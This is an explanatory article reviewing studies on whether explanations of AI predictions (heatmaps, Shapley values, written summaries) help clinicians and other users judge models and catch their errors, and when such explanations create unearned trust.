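- 28 people saw basic information about the model's origin, the candidate's profile and the decision.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

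People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their trust ratings averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its decisions.

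The results on fairness were less consistent. People with more information rated the model as fairer with respect to race, but the ratings for gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. The conditions also differed in the kind of information they gave, as well as the amount. Someone who sees an accuracy of 93.7% without knowing how many candidates usually pass has some reason to be impressed.

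Correll and colleagues deliberately left out importance scores, because accurate scores would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about the material that surrounds a prediction, but it also suggests that accurate scores might have helped.

### Why approval is a poor test of a method

If people prefer explanations that match their expectations, developers who choose a method by user approval can end up with the wrong one. A heatmap that hides a network's fault can look better than a faithful one, as in the example of arthritis and the hospital tag.

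Heatmaps have misled researchers in the same way, looking convincing even for a network with random weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that testing faithfulness requires a deliberate change, such as randomising the weights, and can't rely on whether a reader finds the explanation convincing.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, examined what happens when developers train a model to produce plausible explanations. The usual approach is to minimise

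prediction error + λ × mismatch between the explanation and a human's outline of the object

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue to the training images, such as a coloured square that usually went with one label. Training the explanations to fit the clothing's outline improved their agreement with it by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the clue no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies with the background removed worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They chose λ by accuracy on those same images, so even these gains may be optimistic.

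The first approach can succeed by training the network to have a smaller gradient outside the outline while it still uses the coloured square, which changes the explanation more than the decision. Removing the background also removes the square, so the network has to learn to recognise the clothing.

Agreement with an outline may not even measure what people find convincing. In HIVE, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM heatmap located the object. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values for tables of data, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Standard measures of faithfulness also poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation. A developer therefore can't use faithfulness tests and user surveys interchangeably.

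### When is it reasonable to accept a match?

A doctor who knows that a certain blood marker signals heart failure should use that knowledge when she judges a model. If good models usually rely on the marker and bad ones usually don't, seeing it at the top of a faithful explanation is evidence that the model is good. How much evidence depends on how often the same match would appear for a wrong prediction:

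odds that the prediction is right, afterwards = odds before × P(convincing, if right) / P(convincing, if wrong)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a prediction is correct are 4 to 1. In HIVE's results for Grad-CAM on birds, the likelihood ratio is 72.4/67.2, or 1.08, so a convincing explanation should raise a user's confidence from 80% to 81%. For ProtoPNet the ratio is 1.37, which gives 85%. A user can reasonably become a little more confident, but not almost certain, however well the explanation fits.

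Evidence that people prefer explanations matching their beliefs therefore can't show on its own whether they are biased or reasoning sensibly. Researchers also need to record people's beliefs before showing them the model's output. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) did this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by asking participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first on their own and then with AI assistance. Researchers also need a group that sees the prediction without an explanation, as in the employment agency study, to separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's.

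Studies should also tell participants how accurate the model is, or let them learn it from feedback, so that distrust of an unknown model can't account for the results. They should include explanations that match participants' beliefs for wrong predictions and surprising explanations for correct ones. If participants learned that matching explanations were no more common for correct predictions but still gave them more weight, sensible use of prior knowledge would not account well for the result. The property study recorded beliefs in advance and included a group that saw only predictions, but its participants never learned how often the model was right.

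## Do explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

A doctor who works with a fallible model has to accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Many people expect explanations to help. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has called on developers to let clinicians review the logic of medical AI. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving participants a model with known errors, showing explanations to only some participants, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

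### Heatmaps that showed the fault

In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations under favourable conditions, using heatmaps that pointed to the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

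Two of the nine cases included no AI input, and six included a model's predictions. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with those predictions. In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. In the other three, they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

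| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Yet clinicians who saw these heatmaps did much worse than without AI. Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Here, that meant noticing that the highlighted areas were bone, realising that the model was responding to age, and ignoring its estimate. Someone who stopped at the first step might have dismissed the highlighting as noise and kept the estimate.

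The trial doesn't rule out that the heatmaps helped against bias. Their estimated benefit with the biased models was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or undone nearly two-thirds of the damage those models caused.

The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share q of its cases gets biased predictions and the rest get sound ones, then

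change in accuracy with heatmaps = 4.4 × (1 − q) − 9.1 × q

This is positive as long as q is below about 33%. Without heatmaps, the limit is about 20%. On these estimates, heatmaps make a partly biased model somewhat safer to use, mostly because clinicians lose less and gain more on average rather than because they reliably spot the bias.

### Neurosurgeons and the model's mistakes

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide from brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. For each of 25 scans, the doctors gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap.

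Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant. The model alone was right 88% of the time. Jin and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness, so the result is probably not due to an obviously unsuitable method.

The heatmaps helped doctors little when the model was wrong, which happened in 89 of the 759 decisions. In those cases, the doctors were right 50 times on their own, 42 times after seeing the prediction and 43 times after seeing the heatmap. The wrong predictions led them to abandon eight correct answers. After seeing the heatmaps, they corrected three wrong answers and changed two correct ones to wrong ones.

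The heatmap always came last, so some doctors may have been reluctant to reconsider an answer they had already given twice. The errors also came from only three scans, and a different three might have given a different result. But Jin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the heatmaps failed because they didn't describe any clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a mistake; a highlighted tumour could be either grade.

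The doctors also could not rely on whether a heatmap looked sensible to judge whether a prediction was correct. They rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. In examples that Jin and colleagues selected, the heatmap for one correct prediction scored 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction scored 6.7.

### Factory workers who caught more errors

The best evidence that heatmaps can help comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). All participants saw a model's score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heatmap.

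In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good and defective boards, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps also found more of the defects (93.0% against 82.0%) and took no longer. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heatmaps.

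The two groups improved in different ways. The table shows how often they accepted the model's predictions, with the neurosurgeons for comparison.

| Participants | Help | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists | Score | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |
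| Neurosurgeons | Prediction | 91.3% | 52.8% |
| Neurosurgeons | Prediction and heatmap | 91.9% | 51.7% |

If heatmaps help people judge the model better, the gap between the last two columns should widen. With heatmaps, it grew by about 16 points for the factory workers, but by only 3 for the radiologists and 2 for the neurosurgeons. The radiologists improved mainly because they followed the model more often, including when it was wrong.

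Heatmaps can still be worthwhile. With them, the radiologists accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the right predictions and 6.9 points more of the wrong ones. If those changes stayed the same for other models, heatmaps would raise the share of correct answers whenever the model was right more than about 42% of the time. But the same extra trust would lower accuracy for groups of patients for whom the model is usually wrong, such as those affected by a hidden bias.

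The evidence about errors is narrow here too, because the accuracy figures for the two models imply that each was wrong on only five images. The factory workers' improvement from 13.6% to 3.1% therefore depends on five circuit boards, although many workers saw each one.

### Can the user check the highlighted region?

The factory workers had an advantage over the doctors because they saw a picture of a faultless board next to each one they inspected. When the heatmap highlighted a spot, they could compare the two pictures and see whether a component was missing. They needed only about five seconds per board. Expertise mattered little, since balanced accuracy also rose by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with people recruited online.

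A neurosurgeon who sees a highlighted tumour already knew where the tumour was, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung has no known answer for that patient to check it against. The patch may contain a lesion or a harmless shadow, and the radiologist still has to decide which.

Senoner and colleagues stress that, from the AI's perspective, the heatmap gave no more information than the score, but the location of a suspected defect is new information for the person. The factory heatmaps highlighted deviations from a faultless product, so they may have helped mainly by showing workers where to look. Drawing a box around each suspected defect might have worked as well, even if it revealed nothing about how the model had reached its score.

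An experiment published in 2024 by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions tested boxes of this kind. The researchers gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant. For each physician, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions said to have informed the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

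| Advice | Correct diagnosis with boxes | Correct diagnosis with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. The gain was largest for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians identified when shown boxes and 46% when shown an example. A fracture is easy to miss but fairly easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses in each group were wrong, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance.

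Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it. The physicians didn't seem to notice they were doing this, since the type of explanation didn't significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

Radiologists, not a model, wrote all of this advice and made both kinds of explanation, so the experiment tests how physicians use explanations and not whether any method is faithful. It also had no group without explanations. The boxes were probably better placed than real heatmaps would be, since all seven methods in the earlier chest X-ray benchmark located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did.

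Real heatmaps can highlight areas that doctors don't know how to use. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) studied radiologists judging suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap with the model's certainty raised it by 2.8%. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on features of the lesion itself. Their willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the stated certainty, which suggests that it contributed more to the improvement than the heatmap did.

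Explanations closer to a specialist's own reasoning may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts looked more promising for both opinions and decisions. This seems to conflict with the Johns Hopkins result, but experts provided the boxes in that experiment, while the review covers explanations from actual models.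 Ud Din and colleagues consider the research methodologically fragile.

### A good explanation for a wrong prediction

An explanation may mislead users even when they can check the region it highlights. Suppose a model highlights a real shadow on a lung and calls it a haemorrhage when it is pneumonia. The doctor sees the shadow and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied this problem with 85 doctors and medical students. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues divided the results into four situations:

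| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation mostly incorrect** | Revealing: the errors can expose the mistake | Confusing: the errors can cast doubt on good advice |
| **Explanation mostly correct** | Misleading: the explanation can support the mistake | Convincing: the explanation can support good advice |

Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because gains in some situations cancelled losses in others. In the "confusing" and "misleading" situations, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps than with no explanation. In the other two situations, combining heatmaps with text raised accuracy, though Kayser and colleagues report the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

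Written explanations caused the most overreliance. When the prediction was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with heatmaps. In the "misleading" situation, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the model when they saw text than when they saw no explanation. Yet they liked the text best and the heatmaps least. They also thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate, although all four versions were equally accurate.

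A user can't tell which of the four situations applies without knowing whether the prediction is right. So, as with the bird heatmaps in HIVE, explanations are a useful guide only if they tend to be worse when the prediction is wrong.

The ratings measured whether an explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful, so a faithful heatmap can fall into any of the four situations. The bone heatmaps in Jabbour's trial were in effect "revealing", but many clinicians evidently did not recognise what they showed.

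### More confidence, no more accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who compared eight versions of Shapley values, also had the fraud analysts and other participants review some cases with only the model's risk score. They compared each version with the score alone using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was clearly different from 1. For confidence, three versions had ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. One of these estimates missing features from the known ones, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

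The accuracy results don't rule out a modest benefit. For the version with the ratio of 1.19, the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 77% and 87% of the time with one. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can create unearned confidence than that Shapley values never help.

If people become more confident but no more accurate when they see an explanation, its content may not be the cause. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written summaries of SHAP scores against a control similar to a placebo. A model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and participants judged whether each prediction's error was small, medium, large or very large. All of them saw the SHAP scores. Some also saw a summary of those scores, while others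 saw a placebo summary written for a different week.

| Summary | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The participants were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the summaries. Lukassen and colleagues used them in place of human readers and acknowledge that studies with people are still needed. The results are evidence about AI systems that read explanations, but only weak evidence about how people would behave.

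The placebo result is limited even as a test of language models. Confidence rose by about a tenth of a point, and the increase for the placebo summaries narrowly missed statistical significance. The task may also have been too hard to reveal any benefit. Of the 60 predictions, 29 had a medium error, so always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than any of the three groups was.

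In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the model's inputs to be wildly wrong for the season, which made its predictions unreliable, and asked the language models to identify the unreliable ones. They caught 30% without a summary of the SHAP scores and 15% with one. The summaries accurately described the scores for the altered inputs, but they made strange predictions sound reasonable. For unaltered inputs, the language models correctly called the predictions reliable at least 95% of the time with or without a summary, so their default was to judge predictions reliable.

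### Deliberately faulty explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested faulty explanations on doctors. Their system recommends insulin doses and explains them with an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the system's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The stages were at least a week apart.

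| Help | Average difference from the experts' dose (units) | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations significantly raised confidence, but the gain in accuracy over the recommendation alone was not significant. Less experienced clinicians benefited most from the full system.

He and colleagues then shuffled the scores among the features in ten cases and had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians didn't know about the change. The explanations helped them less and in some cases did harm, especially to the less experienced clinicians' performance. Unlike the language models in the placebo test, these clinicians seem to have responded to the content of the explanations.

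It is harder to say whether the clinicians responded badly. The score that He and colleagues used to measure benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. Someone who sees a nonsensical explanation has good reason to feel less confident, but a score like this can count that doubt as harm. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the study had only eight clinicians and ten cases.

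He and colleagues added rules to the system that could make real errors harder to notice. The rules push the explanations towards medical knowledge, for example by discouraging a negative score where doctors would expect a positive one. This raised the overlap between the experts' most important features and the system's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the rules change only the explanation, so the recommended dose stays the same. If the model lowers a dose for a bad reason, the original scores might reveal it, while the adjusted scores might give the doctor a sensible reason for a wrong dose. He and colleagues tested nonsensical explanations of ordinary recommendations, so they would still need to test sensible explanations of wrong recommendations to find out whether the rules hide errors.
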